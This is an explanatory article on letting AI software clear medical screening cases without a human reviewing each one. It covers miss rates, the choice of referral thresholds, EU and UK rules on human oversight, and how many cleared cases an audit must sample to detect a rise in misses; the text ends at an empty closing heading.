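# AI triage without a human check on every case: error rates, referral thresholds and audit sampling

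## What it means to let AI triage without checking every case

Triage means sorting cases by how much attention they need. Hospitals, screening programmes and airports all do it, and for a long time a trained person looked at every case. Software now does the first sort in some of these services. In a few, it also clears the cases it finds unremarkable without a person reviewing them, which is called autonomous triage. Whether a service can justify this depends mainly on how many cases the software wrongly clears and whether anyone would notice if that number rose.

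A man with diabetes comes for a routine eye check (the figures in this example are invented). A technician photographs the back of each eye, and software scores the photographs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that retinal damage is more likely. The service has set its referral threshold at 0.30, so any case with a higher score goes to a person. His photographs score 0.12, so the software clears him. He gets a letter with a normal result and comes back at the next routine date. If the score had been 0.41, or if one photograph had been too blurred to read, the software would have referred the case to a trained grader.

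Suppose the photographs that scored 0.12 did show damage. The man's case is then a miss, a cleared case that should have gone to a person. Nobody in the service knows this, because nobody has seen the photographs and he may have no symptoms to report. The service will discover the error only if someone opens his file for another reason or the disease shows up later.

### Four ways to divide the work

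The same software can run under four arrangements, and they carry quite different risks.

AI can advise a human grader, who opens every case, sees the AI's score beside the photographs and makes her own decision.

In another arrangement, the software proposes an outcome for each case, which takes effect once a person approves it. Both this and the advisory arrangement are per-case review, since a person looks at every case before anything happens. However, a grader with several hundred proposed all-clears to approve in a shift may do little more than click, and a visible score can sway even a careful reader.

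The software can clear some cases alone while people audit a sample of them. The audit usually comes after the decision has taken effect, so it does little for patients outside the sample. If the software has missed 50 people and the service re-reads a random 2% of cleared cases, the sample will include one of them on average. The service can use the audit to estimate how many more were missed and decide whether to carry on, lower the referral threshold or stop.

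The AI can also clear cases alone with no audit. The service then relies on whatever study it had before launch, and on complaints and late diagnoses to detect any change since then.

A hospital can switch between these four arrangements without changing the software. In all four, cases above the threshold go to a person. Readers therefore learn very little about safety from a sentence such as "the hospital uses AI to triage scans" unless they also know what happens to the cases below the threshold.

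### Measuring the errors

The AI's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it refers. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

Someone who has received an all-clear wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. This is the miss rate among cleared cases, or misses divided by all cleared cases. Medical papers more often report one minus this figure, called the negative predictive value. Both figures depend on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of all cases that have the condition).

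In a hypothetical example, an AI system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% triages 100,000 cases in each of two places. The condition is present in 1% of cases in one place and 10% in the other.

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the condition | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| of these, referred | 950 | 9,500 |
| of these, missed | 50 | 500 |
| Cases without the condition | 99,000 | 90,000 |
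| of these, cleared | 59,400 | 54,000 |
| of these, referred | 39,600 | 36,000 |
| All cleared cases | 59,450 | 54,500 |
| Miss rate among cleared cases | 0.08% | 0.9% |

A person the machine clears is about eleven times as likely to have the disease in the second place as in the first, because the disease is more common there. The machine still refers 95% of the people who have the disease, so each of them has the same 1 in 20 risk of being missed in both places.

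In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

miss rate among cleared cases = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

An all-clear from the AI multiplies a patient's odds of having the condition by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, which here is 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. At 1% prevalence, the odds fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1,188. At 10%, they fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 108. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which a real service cannot take for granted.

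A low miss rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Where only 1% of cases have the condition, a service that cleared people at random would have a miss rate of just 1%. If it cleared 59,450 people that way, it would miss about 595 cases, compared with 50 for the machine. That comparison shows that the machine is plainly useful, but a service omits it by publishing only that "more than 99% of our all-clears are correct".

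All these figures depend on knowing which cases really have the condition. The reference standard is what a study treats as the correct answer, which may be the judgement of one expert grader or a panel, a biopsy, or what happened to the patient over the following years. The choice can change the results considerably. Suppose that 1,000 people in a study have the condition, and the single grader used as the reference standard recognises 900 of them. The machine refers 855 of those 900, so the study reports a sensitivity of 95%. If the machine also refers half of the 100 people the grader overlooked, its true sensitivity is 905 in 1,000, or 90.5%. It has missed 95 people, while the study counted only 45 misses and recorded 50 correct referrals as false alarms.

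This problem is worst for cleared cases. Doctors do not normally biopsy someone whose result was normal, so the best reference standard tends to be unavailable for the cases in which the AI could have missed disease.

### Why services want it, and what to compare it with

Most screening cases are normal. At 1% prevalence, readers who took years to train go through 99 normal cases for every one with the condition. The machine in the example cuts the number of cases they must read from 100,000 to 40,550, which saves nearly 2,000 hours at two minutes a case. About one in 43 of the remaining cases has the condition, compared with one in 100 before triage. Where there are too few readers, the alternative to autonomous triage may be a queue in which scans go unread for months, which is also unsafe for patients.

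A service that keeps per-case review does not have to justify it on these grounds, because AI advice and AI confirmation save much less. If a person must still open all 100,000 cases, the service saves only the time it can cut from each reading.

No service catches every case. Human readers get tired, disagree with one another and overlook things, so the machine's 50 misses should be compared with what readers miss in ordinary work. If a reader with a sensitivity of 90% worked alone through the same 100,000 cases at 1% prevalence, they would miss 100 people, twice as many as the machine.

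Under autonomous triage, a machine that is more sensitive than the reader can still make the service less sensitive, and it cannot by itself make it more sensitive, because the referred cases still go to the reader, who misses some of them. If the two make their errors independently, the machine misses 50 people, the reader misses 10% of the remaining 950, and the service misses 145 in total, compared with 100 for the reader alone. If the machine's 50 misses are all among the 100 that the reader would have missed anyway, the total stays at 100. If there is no overlap, it is 150. Any gain has to come from how the service uses the hours it saves, such as adding a second reader for the referred cases, spending more time on each, or shortening the queue.

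AI triage should be judged by how many people the whole service misses with the AI and without it, measured against the same reference standard. A study that compares the AI with a human reader case by case measures only their relative accuracy on those cases.

### What the law requires

Two EU laws are relevant to this kind of triage. The AI Act puts duties on those who supply and use AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the people whose data such systems process.

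Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes AI in many medical devices. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override the system and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

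As worded, that does not amount to per-case review. The legislators required people to confirm each result only in the fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate.

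The fourth paragraph requires that the overseer be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", but only "as appropriate and proportionate". This could be read as requiring a person to open every case, since nobody can reverse a decision on a case that nobody has opened, but a service could probably comply by letting staff open and overturn any cleared case, in an audit or at the patient's request. Autonomous triage with no audit is harder to defend, because the overseer must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and nobody would notice a rise in misses if nobody ever looked at cleared cases.

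The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The later date applies to medical devices, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) noted when the two institutions announced their deal. A system on the market before its date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, but a tool that a private clinic buys in 2027 and leaves largely as it is could stay outside Article 14 permanently.

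Even the 2028 date is not quite firm for medical devices. The same regulation allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would amend Annex I. The German testing bodies' association, TÜV-Verband, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

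Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies now. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, according to the text reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, these exceptions hold only with explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The safeguards may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

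The Commission wants to loosen this article too. The campaign group EDRi (2026) says the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. Member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but the European Parliament had not settled its own as of October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing wording still applies.

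The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under the amended British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are now generally easier to justify, but a service that uses health data to make them still needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis. It must also tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

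It is unclear whether an all-clear counts as a significant decision, because most all-clears change nothing in a person's life but a miss may change a great deal, and the service cannot tell at the time which is which. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), partly answers this in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. Health effects can make a decision significant, and an organisation that cannot separate significant outcomes from the rest should, according to Leiu's summary, apply the safeguards to all of them. The rules apply less obviously to hold baggage, because they cover decisions about a person, as the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* explains, and an X-ray score is primarily a decision about a suitcase.

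Under the draft, human involvement counts as meaningful only if a trained person reviews every decision while it is still possible to change it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. On that view, auditing a sample of cleared cases, however large, does not turn autonomous triage into human decision-making, so a service that audits 5% of its cleared cases must apply the same safeguards to the other 95% as a service that audits none.

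## Choosing which cases go to a person

If a service lowers its referral threshold, it misses fewer people but its staff must read more cases. It can choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the staff time a review takes. It can also set the highest error rate it will accept, then use cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps errors below that rate.

### Weighing a miss against a review

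Suppose the software gives a case a probability p of having the condition. If the service clears the case, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it refers the case, it pays for one review whatever the outcome. Referral is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a review / cost of a miss

A service that considers one missed case as bad as 500 reviews should refer every case where the probability of the condition is above 1/500, or 0.2%. Among 500 cases at exactly 0.2%, one person on average has the condition, so reviewing all 500 is as bad as missing that person.

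This is a simple form of Chow's rule. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He gave a weight to each kind of error, to correct readings and to rejections (characters the machine leaves unnamed), and looked for the system with the lowest expected weight. Researchers often cite a later paper of his for the rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), for example, credits this approach to his 1970 work. In the general form of the rule, the machine gives no answer whenever its most probable answer is not probable enough. A triage system gives only one answer without a person's check, that the case is clear, so it needs only one threshold.

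The 0.2% threshold is correct only if the reviewer always finds the condition. If she finds it 90% of the time, the expected benefit of a referral falls by 10% and the threshold rises to about 0.22%. Differences in how bad services consider a miss to be affect the threshold far more. A service that considers one miss as bad as 100 reviews would set its threshold at 1%.

Few services can say with confidence how many reviews are worth doing to prevent one miss. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of weighing errors against handovers for an autopilot that can return control to the driver. In other services, the number of reviewers limits how many cases can be referred. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this limit as a cap on the share of cases the machine may pass on. The service ranks its cases by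 the probability of a miss if no one reviews them, and refers from the top until the reviewers run out of time. If the last case they have time for has a probability of 1%, the service is still acting as if a miss were no worse than 100 reviews, and its managers should ask whether they could defend that figure.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 2 in 1,000 of the cases that the software puts at 0.2% must actually have the condition. Many scores are not probabilities. The imaginary eye-screening service described earlier referred cases that scored above 0.30. If that score were a probability, the threshold would imply that a miss is only slightly more than three times as bad as a review, so the score is presumably on some other scale.

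Suppose the software gives each of 10,000 cases a probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. The service clears them all, expecting 10 misses, but there are 100. If the service counts one miss as equivalent to 500 reviews, those 100 misses are equivalent to 50,000 reviews, whereas reviewing every case would have taken 10,000.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities cannot be known in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are inaccurate, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class instead, and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

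Some of these errors are easy to correct. If the software ranks cases in the right order but all its probabilities are too low, the service can compare the probabilities with known outcomes and move the threshold. Confident mistakes are harder to correct. If the software gives a tumour a probability of 0.01% because nothing in its training data looked like that tumour, the case ranks among the most clearly normal ones. A threshold low enough to catch it would send almost every case to a person.

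### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A service can choose a threshold without the costs or the probabilities by collecting cases whose correct answers it knows, called calibration cases, and counting the errors at different thresholds. Taking the threshold that clears the most cases with an acceptable miss rate in this sample is too optimistic. A service that finds no misses among 100 cleared cases could still have a true miss rate of nearly 3%. If it tries enough thresholds, one of them will appear to have an acceptable miss rate by luck.

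Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, deals with both problems. It applies to a selective classifier, a program that answers when it is confident and otherwise declines. The classifier's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the only answer it may give is to clear a case, coverage is the share of cases cleared, and selective risk is the miss rate among them.

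Suppose a service has 10,000 calibration cases. It wants at most 0.2% of cleared cases to be misses and accepts a 5% chance that the method's bound is wrong.

1. The algorithm sorts the cases by score.
2. It treats the less suspicious half as cleared and counts the misses.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true miss rate, which is the rate at which so few misses would turn up only rarely. The search takes 14 steps with 10,000 cases, so "rarely" here means one fourteenth of 5%, or about 0.36% of the time.
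4. If the bound is below 0.2%, it tries clearing more cases. If the bound is above 0.2%, it tries fewer. Each step halves the remaining range.

With invented counts, the first three steps might go like this:

| Cases cleared | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.19% | clear more |
| 7,500 | 9 | 0.12% | 0.27% | clear fewer |
| 6,250 | 4 | 0.06% | 0.21% | clear fewer |

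Nine misses in 7,500 cases is an observed miss rate of 0.12%, which is well under the target but doesn't rule out a true rate above 0.2%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. Their network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to classify all of them. With a target error rate of 1% and a 0.1% allowed chance of exceeding it, the network classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error rate stayed below the calculated bound in all six settings they report for CIFAR-10.

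The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so it does not need calibrated probabilities. It also reveals confident mistakes if the calibration set contains any. The tumour with the very low score would count as a miss even at cautious thresholds, and the service might find that such mistakes left it able to clear few cases or none, which would remove its savings.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general method. For each candidate threshold, the service calculates how likely such good calibration results would be if the error rate were above the limit, and keeps the threshold only if they would be very unlikely. With 1,000 candidates, some would pass by luck, so the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of wrongly keeping a threshold by 1,000. Fixed sequence testing is less strict. It can use the full 5% for each test because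 the service chooses the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data and stops at the first failure.

A triage service would naturally start with a very cautious threshold and relax it step by step, but the first threshold must clear enough calibration cases to have any chance of passing. With a limit of 0.2%, it would have to clear about 1,500 cases without a miss. If it clears only 100, it fails even with no misses, and the procedure stops.

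Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a shorter calculation. They give each error a loss, and choose the least cautious threshold at which

[n/(n + 1)] × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss on one case, and α is the limit. The term B/(n + 1) allows for the next case having the largest possible loss.

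Suppose a service wants to miss at most 5% of people with a condition and has 199 calibration cases from people who have it. A miss has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0, so the requirement becomes (misses + 1)/200 ≤ 5%. The service can use the highest threshold that gives no more than nine misses among the 199. With fewer than 19 such calibration cases, it could meet the 5% limit only by referring everyone.

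The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee is an average over both the new case and the calibration data, so the threshold from a single calibration set can still exceed the error limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the formula on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with the aim of missing no more than 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly 45% of the splits went over 10%, partly through chance in the test images.

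A service usually calibrates once and keeps using the result. Selection with guaranteed risk or Learn then Test is therefore more useful to it, because both limit the chance that this one calibration is bad.

### Which misses the limit covers

A limit on misses means little unless the service says what it divides them by. Suppose it triages 100,000 cases, clears 20,000 of them and misses 100 people. The misses are 0.1% of all cases but 0.5% of cleared cases. In general,

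miss rate among cleared cases = misses as a share of all cases / share of cases cleared

A service that clears few cases can meet a strict limit on misses as a share of all cases and still issue rather unreliable all-clears. Limiting misses as a share of cleared cases is not enough on its own, because even clearing cases at random gives a low miss rate when the condition is rare. A service should also limit the share of people with the condition whom it misses.

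Whether conformal risk control is valid depends on the denominator of the miss rate, because the method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Misses as a share of all cases meet this requirement, since referring more cases cannot create a miss, but misses as a share of cleared cases do not. Suppose a service clears 500 cases with one miss, a rate of 0.2%. If it lowers the threshold so that it clears only 100 cases, and the missed case scores low enough to still be cleared, the rate rises to 1%.

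Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise in this way, their formula can exceed the limit by any amount, up to the largest possible loss. They suggest two repairs, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares. The first replaces each case's loss with its highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This keeps the guarantee for a limited number of calibration cases, but the service may refer many more cases than it needs to. The second does the same to the average loss across cases. It leads to fewer unnecessary referrals, but its guarantee is proven only as the number of calibration cases grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since extended the guarantees to losses of this kind and applied them to selective image classification.

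The older methods are more straightforward for a service that wants to limit the miss rate among its all-clears. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed their algorithm to limit the error rate among the cases that the machine decides. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control the same rate with Learn then Test, by counting errors only among the calibration cases that the machine decides.

A service can also meet an overall limit on missed cases while the software misses them more often in one group of patients. With conformal risk control, the service can calculate a threshold for each group and apply the most cautious one to everybody. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, which are hard to collect for a rare condition in a small group.

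### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm and Learn then Test assume independent draws from the same population. Conformal risk control assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. If a clinic buys a new camera or starts inviting younger people, it can no longer rely on the guarantees, and it will get no on-screen warning.

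Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit loosens as the statistical distance between the calibration cases and new cases grows. They also show how to correct for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose 20% of the calibration cases come from people over 70, but 40% of a new clinic's patients are over 70. The clinic then counts each older calibration case twice and each younger one as three quarters of a case. It can estimate such weights from its new cases without knowing their diagnoses.

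The correction works only if cases that look the same have the same chance of disease in both places. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) studies whether a guarantee about outlining organs carries over to CT scans from a different clinical setting. It does not make this assumption, and it warns that correcting only for the mix of scans may be insufficient. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) says that when the data change, a guarantee requires either reweighting or new calibration cases. When a new scanner changes the images themselves, new calibration cases are the safer choice.

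*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines how a change in prevalence affects the cases that a system releases. If prevalence rises but the disease looks the same on the images, a guaranteed limit on the share of sick people missed still holds, but a guaranteed limit on the miss rate among cleared cases may not. A service that calibrates for sensitivity can recalculate the miss rate among cleared cases from a new estimate of prevalence, while one that has calibrated only for that miss rate must calibrate again.

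### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

A threshold on the machine's confidence doesn't account for how good the human reader is. If the software has low confidence on a type of scan that readers also find hard, a referral takes up a reader's time and may not improve the result. A method called learning to defer instead estimates, for each case, whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right.

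*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mostly at Google and DeepMind that decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's answer or defer to a clinician. It works with an existing AI without retraining it. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to estimate how much better or worse the clinician does than the AI at each score. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because there may be very few cancers at any one score. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where it estimates that the clinician does better, and accepts the AI's answer at the rest. It can accept positive answers as well as negative ones, so in breast screening some women may be recalled for further tests before any clinician has seen their scans.

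The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. The sensitivities below are low partly because this long follow-up includes cancers that appeared well after the scan. British screening usually uses double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

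| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When CoDoC favoured specificity and deferred to double reading, it found about as many cancers as double reading of every case did. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

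The results for a single reader need more caution. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this version as more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. At that workload, however, its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower than double reading's, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was reliably less than five points worse, a margin of about 21 cancers here. A screening programme might well consider that margin too wide.

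In one American test, with a different AI, CoDoC raised specificity from the readers' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity of 96.7%. That test had only about 30 exams with cancer, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three points. At another American centre, the developers used the AI from the English test on a population it had not been trained on, and it did worse than in England. After they retuned CoDoC on local cases, it raised sensitivity from the readers' 50.0% to 56.9% and needed fewer than one reading for every two cases. Deferral can therefore help at a new site, but here the developers had several thousand local cases with known answers for the retuning.

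The tuberculosis study covered 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, with half held back for testing. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists judged from chest X-rays who needed a laboratory test of their sputum. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by between 1.7 and 5.0 points while sending roughly one in every three or four cases to a radiologist. It did not improve the two best systems, because the radiologists were not better than them at any useful range of scores. The researchers then let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer and tuned it on the test data itself, which would normally inflate the results, but there was still almost no gain.

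The researchers simulated all of this on past cases, using opinions that clinicians had already recorded. A reader who sees only difficult scans may behave differently from one who sees every scan. When the work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". Later researchers have built deferral into language models for healthcare, but no trial of CoDoC in a working clinic seems to have followed. Its results from England are a good reason to run one, but they don't yet justify letting it clear mammograms.

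### Unreadable inputs

If a photograph is too blurred to show the retina, the software may still give it a low score because no damage is visible. The service should not treat this as a normal result, because an unreadable photograph gives no information about disease. The patient's chance of disease is still at least roughly the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, that is five times the 0.2% threshold from the cost rule. The case should go to a person, who may be able to read the photograph or may have to ask for another one.

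Some images are sharp but unlike anything in the calibration set, such as a photograph of the wrong part of the body. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how Learn then Test can add a second threshold that rejects such inputs. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and limited the share of ordinary images it could reject to 5%. It rejected more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken pictures from a different collection. However, the guarantee covers only the share of ordinary images rejected, not the share of unusual ones caught, which depends on the detector. It may catch fewer slightly blurred retinal images, because these are much closer to normal retinal images than those pictures were to the training images.

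Referring unreadable images takes staff time, and these images make up a larger share of the readers' work as the software improves. Suppose 5% of 100,000 images are unreadable and the software refers 40% of the rest. The readers get 43,000 cases, 7.5% more than the 40,000 they would get if every image were readable. If better software refers only 10% of readable images, they get 14,500 cases instead of 10,000, an increase of 45%. More than a third of those 14,500 are unreadable, so better photography may save the readers more time than a better algorithm.

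A study that excludes these cases cannot measure this burden. The tuberculosis study, for example, excluded people without a valid chest X-ray. Exclusion is also a problem in calibration, because a service that discards blurred images before setting the threshold has no guarantee for any blurred image that the software later scores as normal. The service should keep blurred images in the calibration set and run them through the same quality check as live cases, so that those that pass the check and get a low score count towards the miss rate.

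## How many cleared cases an audit must check

To find out how often the software misses people now, a service has to check some of the cases the software has cleared, because cases collected before launch only show the miss rate at that time. In a random audit, people review a random sample of cleared cases. The number of cases they need to review depends on how rare misses are and on whether the service wants to prove that the miss rate is low, detect a rise or find the people who were missed.

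### When reviewers find no misses

Suppose reviewers check n cleared cases at random and find no misses. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The service can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95% upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

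Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it before calling an operation safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet. They credit the rule to Hanley, who published it with Lippman-Hand in 1983. If an audit checks 300 cleared cases and finds no misses, the service can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%, or below 0.1% if it checks 3,000 and finds none.

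When prevalence is 1%, about 1% of people cleared at random would have the condition, so a limit of 1% from 300 clean cases is barely any evidence that the software works at all.

*Prediction Models Versus Fibrosis-4 Index (FIB-4) for Advanced Fibrosis* (2026), a review of research on liver disease, reports an audit of this kind. One author checked 500 of the records that software had automatically excluded from the review and found none that belonged in it. The review reported an upper limit of 0.8% on the share wrongly excluded. The rule of three gives 0.6%, so the review used a slightly more cautious formula.

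The rule gives an upper limit, which should not be used as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends combining the audit with what is already known about the risk, such as results from a pre-launch study. A service that entered 0.1% into its cost calculation after 3,000 clean cases might lower its threshold and refer thousands of people to prevent misses that do not exist.

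An audit can also find misses when the software is good. If the true miss rate is 0.02%, reviewers who check 3,000 cases have a 45% chance of finding at least one miss. With one miss, the service needs a sample of about 4,700 cases to support the same 0.1% limit, and with two it needs about 6,300. The service should fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the limit looks good enough.

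A service can review audit results as they arrive by using a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often people look at it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used this method to audit 30,908 image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Its two main procedures typically needed about 1,400 and 1,500 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. A triage service with a miss rate near 0.1% needs a far narrower margin.

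Small audits work well when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires about 4,600 audits.

### Noticing a rise

Suppose the software clears 100,000 cases a year and 100 of them are misses. Reviewers who check a random 10%, the share that British diabetic eye screening has used for normal images, can expect to see 10 of the misses. The other 90 people remain wrongly cleared. The audit also gives only a rough estimate of total misses, because a count of 10 is compatible with a true total from about 50 to 180.

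The count also varies by chance from year to year, so the service needs to decide in advance how many misses should trigger an investigation. If it sets the alarm at 16 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of the years when nothing has changed. If the software's misses double to 200, the reviewers can expect to find 20, and the alarm has about an 84% chance of going off. With a 1% audit and an alarm at four or more, that chance is only about 14%.

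| True misses in the year | Chance of an alarm, 10% audit | Chance of an alarm, 1% audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2% |
| 150 | 43% | 7% |
| 200 | 84% | 14% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 73% |

Even if misses rose fivefold, there would be about a one in four chance that the 1% audit raised no alarm that year. Setting the alarm at three misses found in the audit raises the chance of detecting a doubling to 32%, but causes false alarms in 8% of normal years.

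### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have used the same reasoning, called acceptance sampling, for about a century. In the simplest plan in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the American standards institute NIST, an inspector takes n items at random from a batch, or lot, and rejects it if more than c are defective. The 10% audit above is such a plan, with n = 10,000 and c = 15.

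Engineers use an operating characteristic curve to plot the chance of accepting a lot against its true defect rate. The table gives the chance of rejection instead. The two most important points on the curve give the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot with an acceptable defect rate, and is 5% here for a rate of 0.1%. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with a defect rate the customer would not tolerate, and is 16% for a rate of, say, 0.2%.

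*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the standard values. To reach them, the service would have to audit about 12,400 cases and set its alarm at 19. Inspectors need more cases when the two defect rates are closer together. In one of the chapter's examples, a sample of 51 from a lot of 500 is enough to distinguish a defect rate of 5% from one of 15%, but distinguishing 5% from 8% takes a sample of 226.

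Dodge and Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s, worked out tables for a stricter version. When inspectors reject a lot, they check every remaining item and replace the defective ones. This puts a ceiling on the average number of defects that get through, however bad the incoming lots become. In the triage example, the average number of misses left is

chance of no alarm × misses × 90%

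The average peaks at about 91 a year, when the software misses about 120 people. If it misses more, the alarm goes off so often that the average falls.

A triage service gets this protection only if it re-reads every cleared case after an alarm and its readers find every miss. Re-reading the other 90,000 cases would take 3,000 hours at two minutes each. A factory can also hold a batch until the inspector has finished, whereas a clinic that audits once a year has already sent patients their results. The clinic could hold each week's normal results until reviewers had read that week's sample, but a sample of about 190 cases would contain a miss only about one week in six.

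ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Under its rules, inspectors must check more when defects increase and may check less, or skip whole lots, when quality stays high. A triage service should be careful about skipping lots. *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a lot as material accumulated under uniform conditions, and a software update can suddenly change those conditions.

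### Looking where misses are likelier

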